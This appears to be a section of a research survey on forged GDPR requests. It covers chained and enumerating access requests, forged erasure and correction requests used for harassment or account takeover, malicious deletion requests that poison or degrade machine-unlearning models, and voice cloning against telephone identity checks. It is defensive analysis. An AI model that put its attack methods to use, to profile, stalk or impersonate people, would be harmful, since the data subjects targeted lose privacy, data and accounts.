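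If each forged request has a 1% chance of producing a leak, an attacker who sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of at least one leak, because the chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the chance per request is 2%, the chance of at least one leak rises to 87%. In general, the chance of at least one leak from n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for each.

The researchers describe two leaks from the 214 requests about C (just under 1%) and at least ten from the 206 about B (about 5%). These rates are realistic for an attacker who does not know which organisations hold the victim's data. At a rate of 1%, 99 requests would produce no leak more than a third of the time, so luck may be a large part of why C's first round had none.

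The calculation assumes that requests are independent, so the outcome of one does not change the odds of another. They are not quite independent, because some causes affect many requests at once. An outside data protection officer may use the same poor procedure for every client, and a pseudonym protects its owner at every organisation where they use it. Suppose that half of all victims are careful enough that requests about them never leak data, and that requests about the other half leak data 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one leak in 100 requests about a randomly chosen victim is about 43% instead of 63%.

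Chaining also means the outcomes of the requests are not independent, since one leak may make the next more likely. It can increase the number of leaks but not the chance of the first, because until then the attacker has no leaked data to use.

### Leaks caused by the law

The researchers divide the leaks into two types. *Organisation-induced leaks* happen because an organisation handles a request badly, through a flawed procedure or an individual mistake. *Regulation-induced leaks* happen even though every organisation involved follows the GDPR. The argument for the second type has three premises:

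1. **A correct reply can reveal more than the requester had to prove.** Suppose an organisation stores a person's name, date of birth, bank account number and place of birth. It asks for the first three, which the researchers consider reasonably secure and compliant, and then discloses the place of birth. An attacker who already had the other three facts now has a fourth to use elsewhere.
2. **An organisation that holds nothing must still say so.** Timelex's *All you need to know about the right of access*, a law firm's guide, explains that such an organisation can simply confirm that it processes no data about the requester. The attackers made use of this by writing to every major company in an industry with few large firms, such as airlines or insurers. If all but one reply that they hold nothing, the remaining one probably has the victim as a customer.
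3. **Each organisation judges its own request in isolation.** It cannot see that the same "person" has written to 100 others, and the GDPR does not require anyone to look at the whole series.

The researchers conclude that a series of lawful replies can give an attacker information that helps with further requests, and that better compliance by individual organisations would not stop this. One remedy they suggest is a central clearinghouse that limits how many requests a person can send.

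The premise about correct replies is the weakest. It assumes that an organisation can comply with the law while checking identity with generic identifiers, but the researchers conclude that these identifiers are not secure enough for this purpose. If they are right, the organisation in their example chose a bad check that the GDPR did not require. It would have given the attacker nothing if it had replied only to an address already on file.

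The premise about "we hold nothing" replies is more plausible. An organisation with no record of a person has nothing to check the requester's identity against, and demanding a passport before saying no would mean collecting data it does not need. Singh and Cobbe argue that controllers do not face a trade-off between fulfilling rights and keeping data secure, because they must do both. That is true of a file's contents, but here the confirmation itself leaks information, and a real data subject is entitled to receive it.

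Still, enumeration is unreliable. Some organisations wrongly denied holding data on C, and about a quarter of those that Pavur and Knerr contacted never replied, so an attacker working by elimination would rule out some organisations by mistake. The 99 requests in C's first round identified only three organisations with data on C, and the attackers learned about those three because the organisations asked for proof of identity.

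### How much bad implementation explains

The rival explanation is that organisations implemented the law badly. *Weaponizing the GDPR* (Gladis, Hartwich and Salge, 2022), an earlier conference paper from the same project on the same 718 requests, offered this explanation and included "flawed implementations" in its subtitle. Di Martino and colleagues (2022) likewise report that earlier experiments mostly blamed poor policies and a lack of technical knowledge.

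The 2026 results largely support this view. The researchers call organisation-induced leaks the main source of data and regulation-induced leaks a supplement. The hotel chain, the car rental company, the energy provider and the automobile association all made avoidable mistakes. So did an organisation that protected the files it sent about A but left the file names readable, which revealed a life insurance contract and the details of a building loan. If all of them had used proof of possession wherever they could, the attackers would probably have learned few of the identifiers in the table, but they would still have had a partial list of the organisations that dealt with each victim.

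But the law also makes some of these mistakes more likely. After the attacks, the researchers interviewed 21 data protection officers, some from organisations that the attackers had targeted. All of them said they assume by default that someone who sends an access request has a genuine reason to do so. An airline's officer asks for more proof only if "there are signs that something is not quite right". An officer at a tourism company felt caught between security and the duty to make requests easy, saying "you are not allowed to raise the hurdles too far". The attackers exploited this duty by telling staff that a demand for proof was excessive, which persuaded some to accept less.

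The GDPR's vague wording gave the attackers another opening, because its recital on identity checks calls for "all reasonable measures" and they could argue about what was reasonable. Several officers also found the one-month deadline hard to meet because their organisation's records were scattered or partly on paper. The researchers still count the resulting leaks as organisation-induced, since a well-trained officer could have resisted. It would be fairer to attribute them to both the organisation and the law.

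Other answers suggest a lack of preparation. The officer of a national hostel chain was embarrassed to admit that they had never considered forged requests. Almost all the officers said a censored scan of an identity card would be enough proof. An officer at a large German healthcare company thought criminals would not usually bother to forge one.

The researchers tested this after the main experiment. They made a poor black-and-white scan of one victim's real card and blacked out everything except the name, date of birth and address. An officer who had earlier refused the request for lack of proof now accepted it, although the scan showed only details already stated in the original request.

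### Whether the real person would notice

In 2022 Di Martino and colleagues thought it hard to say whether chaining could work on a large scale, because organisations often reply to the address on file as well as to the attacker's address, so the real person may find out and warn other organisations. In the experiment by Bufalieri and colleagues, the organisations that sent a confirmation message to the victim's real address then broke off contact with the attacker.

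The arithmetic of many attempts works against the attacker here. Suppose that one in five of the organisations an attacker writes to holds data on the victim, and that one in ten of those contacts the victim directly. Each request then has a 2% chance of producing a warning, and 100 requests have an 87% chance of producing at least one. (The first figure is invented, and the second is close to Bufalieri and colleagues' five in 51.)

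*From Shield to Sword* acknowledges that sending more requests makes the victim more likely to notice. But the victims in its experiment knew about the attack from the start and had agreed to stay passive, so the results show only how far chaining can go when nobody interferes.

A warning is only useful if the user has time to act on it. Singh and Cobbe describe a social media platform that emailed the user as soon as someone requested a copy of their data, but made the whole archive available about 19 minutes later. Someone who sees a warning has no central place to report it, so they would have to write to every organisation that might hold their data, without knowing which ones the attacker will try next.

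If an attacker sends all the first-round letters on the same day, a warning to the victim may come too late to prevent that round's leaks. It can still stop the later rounds, which chaining depends on. Warnings do little against enumeration, because an organisation that holds nothing on the victim has no address to send one to.

### Whether AI agents remove the limit on scale

Pavur and Knerr concluded that the method suited attacks on chosen individuals but was not yet a mass threat like phishing. They could easily send generic requests with a short script, but the replies were harder to handle because they came in many forms and sometimes contained clues that a person had to interpret. Di Martino and colleagues found a similar limit in 2022, because finding a victim's basic details on social media took manual work.

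Both limits concern reading and searching, which language models can now do with little effort. The researchers thought attackers might soon use AI to find organisations, write requests and extract data from replies. They also asked ChatGPT to write a forged request and found it as persuasive as the ones their attackers had written.

More recent work covers much of the rest of the process. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes AI agents that can run an entire phishing campaign. They collect information about the target, build a profile, write and send the emails, then analyse the results to improve. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes groups of agents that each ask for a different piece of information and combine the answers into a profile of the victim, which closely resembles chaining.

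There is also evidence that AI can keep up a long deception. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of scams that build a false romance before asking for money, people exchanged messages with either an AI agent or a human operator over seven days. They trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for human operators. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) analyses 18,648 simulated conversations in which one model played the scammer and another the victim. The scammer's tactics matched known patterns of social engineering, but the simulation cannot show how often real people would give in.

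None of these studies involved forged access requests, so the claim that an agent could run the whole attack is an inference. It is a fairly safe one for the clerical work, because reading a reply, noting what proof the organisation wants, saving new facts and choosing the next organisation are ordinary tasks for current models. The evidence on persuasion applies less well, because people in the romance study had a week to form a bond with the agent, while a data protection officer receives a formal letter and may exchange only two or three messages.

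Automation would mainly let an attacker send more requests. With a 1% chance of a leak per request, 200 requests give an 87% chance of at least one leak, the same as 100 requests at 2%. Automation would not help against an organisation that replies only to the address on file, however convincing the request. It would not speed up successive rounds of requests much, because organisations can take a month to reply, though an agent could work on many victims at the same time.

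An attack on thousands of people might also be noticed. Even the company with nine million customers in the 2022 interviews received so few access requests that several hundred forged ones in a month would be hard to miss. An attacker who targeted a few people through hundreds of organisations would avoid this, since each organisation would see only a handful of requests. Cheap automation therefore probably increases the danger most for people whom someone has a particular reason to target.

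It is unclear whether criminals already use access requests in this way. Di Martino and colleagues interviewed three data protection officers. Two had found no sign of it, although one of them said that some requesters stopped replying when asked for proof of identity. The third had seen someone repeatedly make requests with another person's email address, and also described a divorce in which one former partner had tried to use an access request to get the other's data. A former partner already knows the victim's date of birth and address, so they don't need to chain requests to find them.

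## Forged erasure and correction requests

A former partner could forge an erasure request to destroy years of the victim's photographs and messages, or forge a request to "correct" an email address and take over the account that contains them. Data security usually aims to keep data confidential, accurate and available. A forged access request damages confidentiality, while forged corrections and erasures damage accuracy and availability.

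In the access experiments, some controllers believed the forged request but still kept the data safe because they sent the file to an address they already held. That safeguard doesn't work for erasure and correction requests, because the harm occurs in the controller's systems once staff act, and the forger doesn't need a reply.

However, the victim is more likely to notice a forged erasure or correction than a leaked copy of their data, which changes nothing on their side. A person whose login stops working will probably ask why. They may take months to notice if they rarely use the account, and may never do so if they have not heard of the company.

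### Accidental deletions and changes

None of the experiments described so far was designed to test forged erasure requests. All the forged-request experiments that Di Martino and colleagues compared in 2022 concerned access. The available evidence on forged erasure comes from access tests that went wrong.

The 3% of organisations that misread Pavur and Knerr's letter (two or three of the 83) deleted Knerr's account without any identity check. An adult website did the same in a test by Bufalieri and colleagues. Its data protection officer told the attacker what kind of data the site stored and said they had deleted the account, which the researchers confirmed. The site had sent a full copy of the data when the request came from the genuine address, so the officer had probably noticed the false address and thought deletion was the safe response. But nobody told the account's owner, and the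 reply confirmed to the attacker that the victim had used an adult site.

In the 2021 Belgian retest, a retailer claimed the registered letter had never arrived because the postcode was wrong. The researchers pointed to the letter's tracking number and the address in the retailer's privacy policy. The retailer then removed all the victim's data and acted as if it had never held any.

Four or five of the 174 controllers in these three tests deleted data that nobody had asked them to delete. This is weak evidence of how often a forged erasure request would succeed, but the rate would presumably be higher, since staff would only have to follow the request.

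There is slightly more evidence on corrections. During access tests, two controllers attached the attacker's email address to the victim's account. Cagnazzo and colleagues deliberately changed victims' contact details before making access requests.

In late 2018, Di Martino and colleagues used a false email address and an altered identity card to request a victim's data from an international financial institution. The institution put the data on its own online platform, which the researchers could not enter. When they complained that nothing had arrived, it posted a paper copy to the victim's real home, so it had still leaked nothing. Two days later the researchers wrote again from the false address, asking the institution to remove the victim's telephone number and change the recorded level of education. It confirmed the changes the next day.

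The institution was careful about where it sent data, but this did not protect the record. Removing the telephone number could also make a later attack easier, since a controller cannot call a customer whose number it no longer has. The researchers tried this at only one organisation and left the right to correction for future work.

The lack of tests matters because access requests may be less common than correction and erasure requests. A Belgian company with revenue above €1 billion told Di Martino and colleagues that it received 1,200 to 1,600 requests for access, correction or erasure between May 2018 and March 2021. Only 100 to 200 were for access, so more than 80% were for correction or erasure.

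### Why someone would forge them

The motives below are inferences from what each kind of request could achieve. The data protection officers interviewed in Belgium answered a question about forged access requests, not forged erasure requests.

Harassment requires the least skill, because the attacker only wants the data to disappear. A forged request could delete someone's photo library, reputation as a marketplace seller or job applications. People close to the victim are also best placed to pass identity checks. Di Martino and colleagues warn that, if a couple is divorcing, one partner may answer when the controller telephones to confirm a request made in the other's name.

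Someone accused of sending threats might try to erase the recipient's account, along with the messages. A fraudster who opened an account in a real person's name has a similar reason to delete it before that person finds out, and controls the email address on file. When a debt collector later contacts the victim, the login records that would have shown their innocence may no longer exist.

To take over an account, an attacker forges a correction request rather than an erasure request. Once the controller changes the email address on file to the attacker's, the attacker can request a password reset and use the emailed link to log in. The attacker will then also pass any identity check that relies on the login or the email address on file.

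### What the law preserves

A controller can refuse to erase data under the exceptions in Article 17(3) of the GDPR, which cover legal obligations, legal claims, freedom of expression, public health, and archiving or research in the public interest. The exception for legal obligations probably limits forged erasure the most. For example, EU anti-money-laundering law requires banks to keep identity documents and transaction records for five years after a customer leaves, and tax law requires businesses to keep invoices. A forger could get a bank customer's online profile closed, but the bank could not lawfully destroy the payment history.

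These duties protect records that the state or the business may need. No law requires a photo site to keep someone's family pictures, so the data a person would miss most is often the least protected. The exception for legal claims also helps little in practice, because the controller has to know about the dispute. A messaging service that receives an ordinary erasure request has no reason to suspect that the account contains evidence.

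Deleting or altering personal data for an impostor is a personal data breach under Article 4 of the GDPR, whose definition includes unlawful destruction, loss and alteration as well as disclosure. The controller must normally report it to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

### Waiting periods and notice to the old address

Unlike disclosure, erasure can be made reversible if the controller waits before destroying the data. A waiting period might work like this:

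1. The controller suspends the record. It hides the account, stops using the data, and refuses access requests and changes of contact details.
2. It sends a notice to every email address, telephone number and postal address that it held before the request.
3. If the person objects, it restores the record.
4. If nobody objects by the deadline, it deletes the data permanently.

The notice has to go to the old contact details, including any replaced recently. Otherwise a forger could change the email address, wait a week, request erasure and receive the notice at the new address. For a correction, the controller can notify the old address and, for some days, refuse to use the new one for password resets or copies of data. That would probably have stopped the attack by Cagnazzo and colleagues.

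If a controller's identity check let through 10% of forged erasure requests, and 80% of victims read the notice and objected in time (both figures are invented), only 2% of forged requests would cause permanent loss. The notice has to reach the victim, so it doesn't help if the controller's contact details are missing or out of date, or if the attacker reads the victim's email.

Waiting can also harm genuine requesters. Someone leaving an abusive partner may need data removed quickly, and a notice to a shared mailbox could alert the partner. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", so a hold of two weeks is easier to defend than one of several months. Deletion protects against forged access requests, and Pavur and Knerr advise people to request it from services they no longer use. Suspending the record at once gives a genuine requester most of that protection during the wait.

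The right precautions also depend on the data. A person might not miss a marketing profile held by a data broker, so deleting one by mistake does little harm, even when a single request reaches many brokers, as it does through California's central deletion platform.

### Deletion requests aimed at AI models

Erasure is harder when a company has used the data to train an AI model, because deleting the original file does not change the model, which may still reproduce what it learned. *Machine unlearning* means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen examples. The surest method is to retrain the model without them, but that is too expensive for large models, so researchers have developed approximations.

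A common unlearning method is *gradient ascent*. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that reduce its errors on the training examples. Gradient ascent instead takes steps that increase its errors on the examples to be forgotten, the *forget set*. Some versions also try to preserve performance on the remaining examples, the *retain set*.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, tested what happens when a forget set contains data that was never in the training set. Their attacker starts with genuine training images, alters them slightly and asks the service to forget the altered versions. If f is the model, U the unlearning procedure and X the submitted images, the attacker looks for the X that maximises

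L(U(f, X)),

where L is the model's error on the retain set after unlearning. The attacker repeatedly changes the pixels in whichever direction increases L. With a full copy of the model, they can calculate that direction exactly. Without one, they try small random changes and measure the effect.

The researchers attacked image classifiers trained on two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using forget sets of 10 to 100 images. In the worst cases, an attacker with full access reduced accuracy on new images to 3.6% on CIFAR-10. Random guessing would score 10% on that dataset, which has ten categories. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, accuracy fell to 0.4%.

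Attackers who could only measure the model's errors reduced accuracy to 8.5% and 1.3%, according to the paper's summary. The CIFAR-10 figure does not fit the detailed results, where accuracy on new images fell by at most 38 percentage points, which would leave it at around 50%. This version of the attack also requires the attacker to know the model's error after each trial unlearning. Against a real service, an attacker would have to submit many trial requests or prepare the images on a similar model. Ten images prepared on a different CIFAR-10 model reduced the target's accuracy on the retain set by 48 points on average, but 100 images reduced it by less than 4.

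A service could compare each submitted image with its stored training data. Huang and colleagues tried six such checks, and none could stop the attack without also rejecting many genuine requests. A real user may submit a copy that lost detail in compression, so the check has to tolerate small differences. The attacker's changes could be even smaller than those from compression, and most checks then did worse than chance at telling the two apart.

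The researchers also considered having the service find the closest match in its own files and unlearn that instead. This keeps altered images out, but the attacker can still choose which genuine images to submit. They tried 3,000 random selections for each forget-set size. With ten images, the most harmful selection raised retain-set error to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for a normal selection.

### One attacker posing as many data subjects

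If each person contributed one photograph, an attacker who wants ten particular photographs removed must make requests in ten people's names. The attacker can forge requests from real contributors or, with more preparation, sign up as ten invented people, contribute the photographs and later withdraw them. The second method defeats most identity checks because each invented person has a working mailbox and login and did supply the data.

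The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a two-step attack. The attacker contributes poisoned data that would teach the model some harmful behaviour, and other data that cancels its effect, so the finished model seems normal. The attacker then asks the service to forget the cancelling data, and the harmful behaviour appears. Comparing the request with the training set does not reveal the attack, because the data really is there.

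Deletion can also expose people who made no request, as Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*. Suppose five people earn 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000, and a service publishes the median, 40,000. If the person earning 60,000 withdraws, the median becomes 30,000 (taking the lower of the middle two), and the service has revealed someone else's exact salary.

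Publishing only an approximate figure prevents this leak, but an attacker with many records can still get around it. In one of the researchers' examples, each real person holds a different number between 1 and n, and the attacker adds 3n copies of every number. The service publishes an approximate count of the numbers whose total copies leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. To test whether a real person holds the number 17, the attacker deletes two copies of it. The attacker's remaining copies leave a remainder of 1, so 17 adds to the count only if a real person also holds it. Deleting a third copy resets the test. The approximation hides the effect of a single number, but the attacker can test large groups and combine the answers to reconstruct almost the whole dataset.

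With n at 1,000, this takes three million fake records. Cohen and colleagues prove that for another task the attacker needs only a few, a number that can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset. The result holds even if the service retrains perfectly after every deletion, so better unlearning would not prevent the attack. They chose the task to make the proof work, and the result does not show that ordinary models leak this way. They propose a stricter standard, under which deletions must reveal nothing beyond the original output and the deleted values. A service that publishes an exact sum can meet it, because each deletion reveals only the value removed.

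### Language models

Most of the language-model research concerns damage that builds up over many requests. According to the review *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), a model often loses much more than 3% of its usefulness with each round of unlearning, and a real service would probably receive far more than 20 requests. Even at 3% a round, 20 rounds would leave a model with about 54% of its usefulness (0.97²⁰). *FIT to Forget* (2026) lists repeated deletion requests as a deliberate attack. Limiting requests per person would not stop someone with 20 identities. Processing requests in batches might help more because it reduces the number of rounds.

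An attacker may not need carefully designed data either. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports experiments with invented authors, only some of whom the model had learned about. Trying to make the model forget the others made unlearning unstable and reduced its general performance, even though the requests were not malicious. A forged request about an invented person would also target something the model had never learned.

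*LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) found that unlearning still works when the submitted text is incomplete or reworded. This helps people making genuine requests, who seldom have an exact copy of what a company used, but the researchers warn that attackers could also exploit it. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) presents deletion requests designed to make a model give wrong answers with convincing reasoning.

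These results are proofs and laboratory experiments, and none of the papers reports an attack on a company's public deletion service. In 2024, Huang and colleagues considered the immediate risk low because few services had deployed unlearning. The attacks on a model's performance work only if a request changes the model's parameters, so a provider is much less exposed if it deletes the user's account and stored conversations and leaves them out of the next model it trains.

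*FIT to Forget* describes CURaTE, a system that leaves the model unchanged and refuses questions that match earlier deletion requests. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes a design in which the requester supplies only a name or similar identifier, and the provider finds and removes the information the model holds about that person. An attacker can't submit harmful data this way, but can easily submit someone else's name. Unless the provider checks who is asking, anyone could make the model forget a rival, a critic or a former partner.

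## Cloned voices and identity checks by telephone

A controller that doubts a request can check it by telephone. Staff or software can judge callers by their voices, staff can ask for facts from the customer's record, or the controller can ring the number it already holds to ask the customer about the request. Voice cloning defeats checks on the voice itself and makes a caller who knows the right facts more convincing, but by itself it does not get an attacker past a call to the number on file.

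### How voice cloning works

Cloning software imitates a particular person from a sample of their speech. *De-AntiFake* (2025), a paper on defences against cloning, describes the usual steps:

1. The software turns the sample into a *speaker embedding*, a list of numbers that describes how the voice sounds, whatever the words.
2. The attacker types a script. An acoustic model combines it with the embedding and produces a spectrogram, a map of the energy at each pitch from moment to moment.
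3. Another program, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into audible speech.

In a variant called *voice conversion*, the attacker speaks instead of typing, and the software keeps the words but replaces the voice. This probably suits telephone calls better, since the attacker can answer questions without stopping to type.

Cloning once took hours of the target's speech. Newer "zero-shot" systems can imitate someone whose voice was not in their training data. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, list what six current systems need for each voice:

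| System | Speech needed | Training time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-SoVITS (open source) | 0.5 to 2 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| Bert-VITS2 (open source) | 1 to 5 minutes | About 2 hours |
| RVC (open source, voice conversion) | 10 to 30 minutes | About 2 hours |
| ElevenLabs | 2 to 30 minutes | About $0.73 |
| Doubao | 0.5 to 2 minutes | About $15 |
| Aliyun | 20 to 30 minutes | About $645 |

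A voice can be cloned from even less speech. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned each person's voice from two short recordings, using an ElevenLabs service that started at $5 a month. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) describes clones made from a single sentence.

A stranger can find enough speech from anyone who lectures or appears on podcasts, and a former partner may have years of voice messages.

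### Whether listeners can tell

Someone who hears a clone might notice that it does not sound like the right person, or that it does not sound human.

Barrington and colleagues tested the first possibility by playing pairs of clips to 304 people, without mentioning AI, and asking whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener answered "same" for all pairs of real clips from one speaker, 83% of pairs that matched a real clip with its clone, and 11% of pairs from two people with similar voices.

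*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reports a larger and harder test, in which 1,290 listeners compared recordings of 100 public figures from interviews and podcasts. Listeners judged two recordings to be of the same speaker in 69% of responses when both were real recordings of one person, 59% when one was a clone of that person, and 26% when they came from two people of the same sex, age bracket and accent group. An organisation that relied on such judgements would turn away real customers 31% of the time and accept clones 59% of the time. In most trials the listener did not recognise the speaker, like a call-centre agent comparing a caller with an old recording.

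Most agents have no recording of the person's voice, so they can judge only whether the caller sounds like the person described in the record, such as a 70-year-old man. Any accomplice with a suitable voice could pass this check, so the attacker doesn't need a clone. Cloning matters more where staff know the person, as a school secretary or a family doctor's receptionist might.

Trying to hear whether a voice is AI-generated works little better. Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people to label single clips as real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly labelled 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones. At those rates, an agent who refused every caller who sounded artificial would turn away a third of real customers and still accept 39% of clones. Listeners did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, so an agent may judge voices more accurately in a real conversation.

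*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 50 listeners each, in which clones made from about four minutes of speech could sound as real as human voices. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from the human recordings too, which may have favored the clones.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 listeners could tell AI voices from human ones, using scripts from typical scam calls. They labelled only 37.5% of the clips correctly, when guessing would give 50%. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI, often with moderate or high confidence. The study is small and used stock AI voices rather than clones of particular people. But it suggests why the usual advice to listen for pauses and filler words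 is unreliable, since both sets of scripts included the same "uh" and "um".

Training may not help much either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, published in March 2026, brief listening practice changed how people's brains responded to AI voices but did not make people better at identifying them.

### Voiceprints

Some banks and other services use software to recognise a customer's voice. This is *speaker verification*. When a customer enrols, the software stores an embedding of their voice, often called a voiceprint. On a later call it makes a new embedding and measures how close the two are, usually by their cosine similarity:

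similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a is the stored embedding and b is the new one. The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The software accepts the caller if the similarity is above a chosen threshold.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* that, despite the word "voiceprint", there is no evidence that a voice is as fixed as a fingerprint. Recordings of a person's voice vary with mood, age, microphone and telephone line, a problem that researchers at Bell Laboratories described in a classified report in 1944. Verification software therefore has to tolerate some difference between recordings, and a good clone can fall within that tolerance.

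Hong and colleagues trained a voice verification model of a widely used type and set its threshold so that only one in 10,000 ordinary impostors would pass. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with the three open-source systems in the table, using 20 minutes of speech from each. The model accepted 43% of the clones made with RVC, 56% of those made with GPT-SoVITS and 83% of those made with Bert-VITS2.

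A similarity threshold high enough to stop most clones would also lock out many customers. The clones' average similarity to the real speaker ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, and two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8.

The paper's summary refers to commercial verification systems, but the researchers trained the model it describes themselves. A bank's live service may add other defences. The 20 minutes of speech is also far more than the shortest samples in the table, so these rates may not apply to a clone made from half a minute. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* reports that all its clones, including those made from one sentence, scored above 0.70 on a different verification model, but scores from different models are not directly comparable.

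Most controllers could not use a voiceprint to verify who is making a data request, because they have no recording of the customer's voice and the GDPR discourages keeping one just for that purpose.

### Software that detects synthetic speech

A detector checks a recording for traces left by speech software, rather than identifying the speaker. Researchers usually report a detector's *equal error rate*, the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes it accepts equals the share of real speech it rejects.

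The best detector that Hong and colleagues tested had an equal error rate of 0.83% on clones from the systems that had produced its training examples. On 326 clips that included speech from eight unfamiliar systems, the rate was 24.84%. At that rate, a controller with 10,000 genuine callers a year would wrongly flag about 2,500 of them and miss about a quarter of the clones.

Background noise also raised the rate, from 0.83% to 16.24%, but training the detector on noisy speech lowered it to 2.55%. Unfamiliar systems are a harder problem because the attacker chooses the software. Hong and colleagues note that new designs appear every month, while retraining a detector takes months or years.

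*Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* tested the commercial detector HIVE, with better but uneven results. The researchers recorded one genuine utterance through a microphone and through WhatsApp, and cloned it with three commercial tools. When the clones spoke different words from the original recording, HIVE rated 13 of 15 clips at least 0.83 likely to be fake, but the other two below 0.20. When the words were the same, it missed both ElevenLabs clones, scoring them 0.00 and 0.04. Identical words are unlikely in forensic work, according to the researchers, but would be normal for a telephone service that asks every caller to repeat a fixed passphrase.

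### Callers who know the right facts

The best-documented case of a telephone impostor obtaining personal data did not involve voice cloning. In 2018 a woman called the helpline of the German company 1&1 Telecom to get her former partner's new mobile number. She pretended to be his wife and gave his name and date of birth, and the employee told her the number. According to Clifford Chance's *German court slashes GDPR fine* (2021), the regulator's proceedings began after the customer pressed criminal charges for stalking. Clifford Chance calls the woman his ex-wife, while Data Protection Report (2020) calls him her ex-boyfriend.

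In December 2019 the BfDI, Germany's federal data protection regulator, fined 1&1 €9.55 million for failing to protect customer data as Article 32 of the GDPR requires. The BfDI stressed that the company's weak telephone identity check had put every customer at risk. The employee who carried out the check had followed the company's guidelines, Inside Privacy reports.

On 11 November 2020 the Regional Court in Bonn agreed that 1&1 had broken the law but cut the fine to €900,000. The court called the violation minor because it was a single, unintentional case involving no sensitive data, and there was no sign of a mass leak. It also held that the regulator had given too much weight to the company's turnover. Both sides withdrew their appeals, which made the judgment final. The BfDI (2020) welcomed the finding that 1&1 was liable.

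The woman did not claim to be the customer, so 1&1 should have checked whether he had authorised her. It accepted two generic identifiers as proof of authority, although a former partner would know both.

She could have used a cloned voice to claim to be the customer himself. A rule against discussing an account with relatives would have stopped her when she posed as his wife, but not if she had sounded like the customer and known his date of birth. The clone would have made her story more believable, but she would still have passed the check because of the facts she knew.

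A company can strengthen such a check by asking for better facts. The court thought 1&1 could easily have asked for contract details or a customer number. DZ-CP (2021) reports that, after the complaint, the company began asking for a customer, contract or order number, a date of birth or email address, and the last four digits of the customer's bank account number. At the end of 2019 it replaced these with a five-digit PIN.

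The PIN is probably the better protection. A former partner may have old bills that show the customer number, and the attackers in *From Shield to Sword* obtained all three victims' bank account numbers. A PIN that appears on no document and that no other organisation holds is harder to collect, though a customer might still have told a partner.

The number on the agent's display does not help prove who is calling, because a caller can falsify it. Di Martino and colleagues (2019) call this "a relatively trivial task" and suggest it may be why the GDPR allows a controller to give someone their data orally only if they have proved their identity "by other means". On their reading, a controller that receives an access request by telephone should not rely on the call itself to identify the caller, however familiar the voice. It could send a code to the email address on file and ask the caller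 to read it back. The 1&1 judgment rested instead on the general duty of security, which applies to every helpline call, even if the caller does not mention data rights.

It is not known how often an impostor could obtain a whole file by telephone. The access-request experiments used email, web forms and letters, and *From Shield to Sword* explicitly barred telephone impersonation. No later published test of forged data requests seems to have allowed it, with or without a cloned voice. The nearest evidence comes from ViKing, an experimental system that connects a language model to speech software and a telephone line. Bhatti and colleagues report that it got sensitive information from people at substantial rates, but the participants were the targets of simulated scams, not staff deciding whether to release a customer's file.

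### Calling the number on file

When the controller makes the call, the attacker's voice doesn't matter, because someone else has the phone. Faking a caller's number doesn't help either, since it only affects calls the attacker makes. Only two of the 55 organisations in the 2019 Belgian experiment used this check.

One of them was an international financial institution. The attackers emailed it a forged request with the victim's name and date of birth, and it sent a short answer to the victim's original email address. When the attackers complained that the deadline was near, it forwarded that answer to the false address. They then demanded the data in a machine-readable format. The next day an employee called the victim on the number the institution already had, and asked for a place of birth, the original email address and details from the account. The institution then sent the data to the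 original email address.

Where the data was sent mattered as much as the call, because the person who answered was the real customer and would pass any identity check. If staff had taken the correct answers as approval and sent the file to the address the request came from, the call would have helped the attacker. The employee therefore needs to ask whether the customer made the request and where they want the data sent.

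A call to the number on file can still fail in several ways:

- **The attacker has changed the number.** A forged correction request can do this, so staff need to use a number that was there well before the access request.
- **The attacker has hijacked the number.** In a SIM swap, someone persuades a mobile operator to move a customer's number to a new SIM card. The security of the call then depends on how well the operator checks identity, and 1&1 shows that a telecommunications company can do this badly. After that case the BfDI also investigated the checks at other telecommunications companies.
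- **The attacker lives with the victim.** This is the risk that Di Martino and colleagues (2022) raised about divorcing couples, and cloning makes it worse. A woman who picks up her husband's phone would normally sound like the wrong person, but voice conversion could let her answer as him.

These calls also put customers at risk, because someone who gets used to answering security questions from an unexpected caller may do the same for a scammer who claims to be from the same company. A controller can avoid this by asking only whether the customer made the request, and by letting anyone suspicious hang up and ring the company's published number.

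## Forged identity documents and cloned faces

A controller that has no telephone number on file often asks the requester for a copy of an identity document instead. Some also ask for a selfie to compare with the document's photograph. A copy is much weaker evidence than the document itself, and the selfie helps only if the photograph shows the data subject.

### What a copy leaves to check

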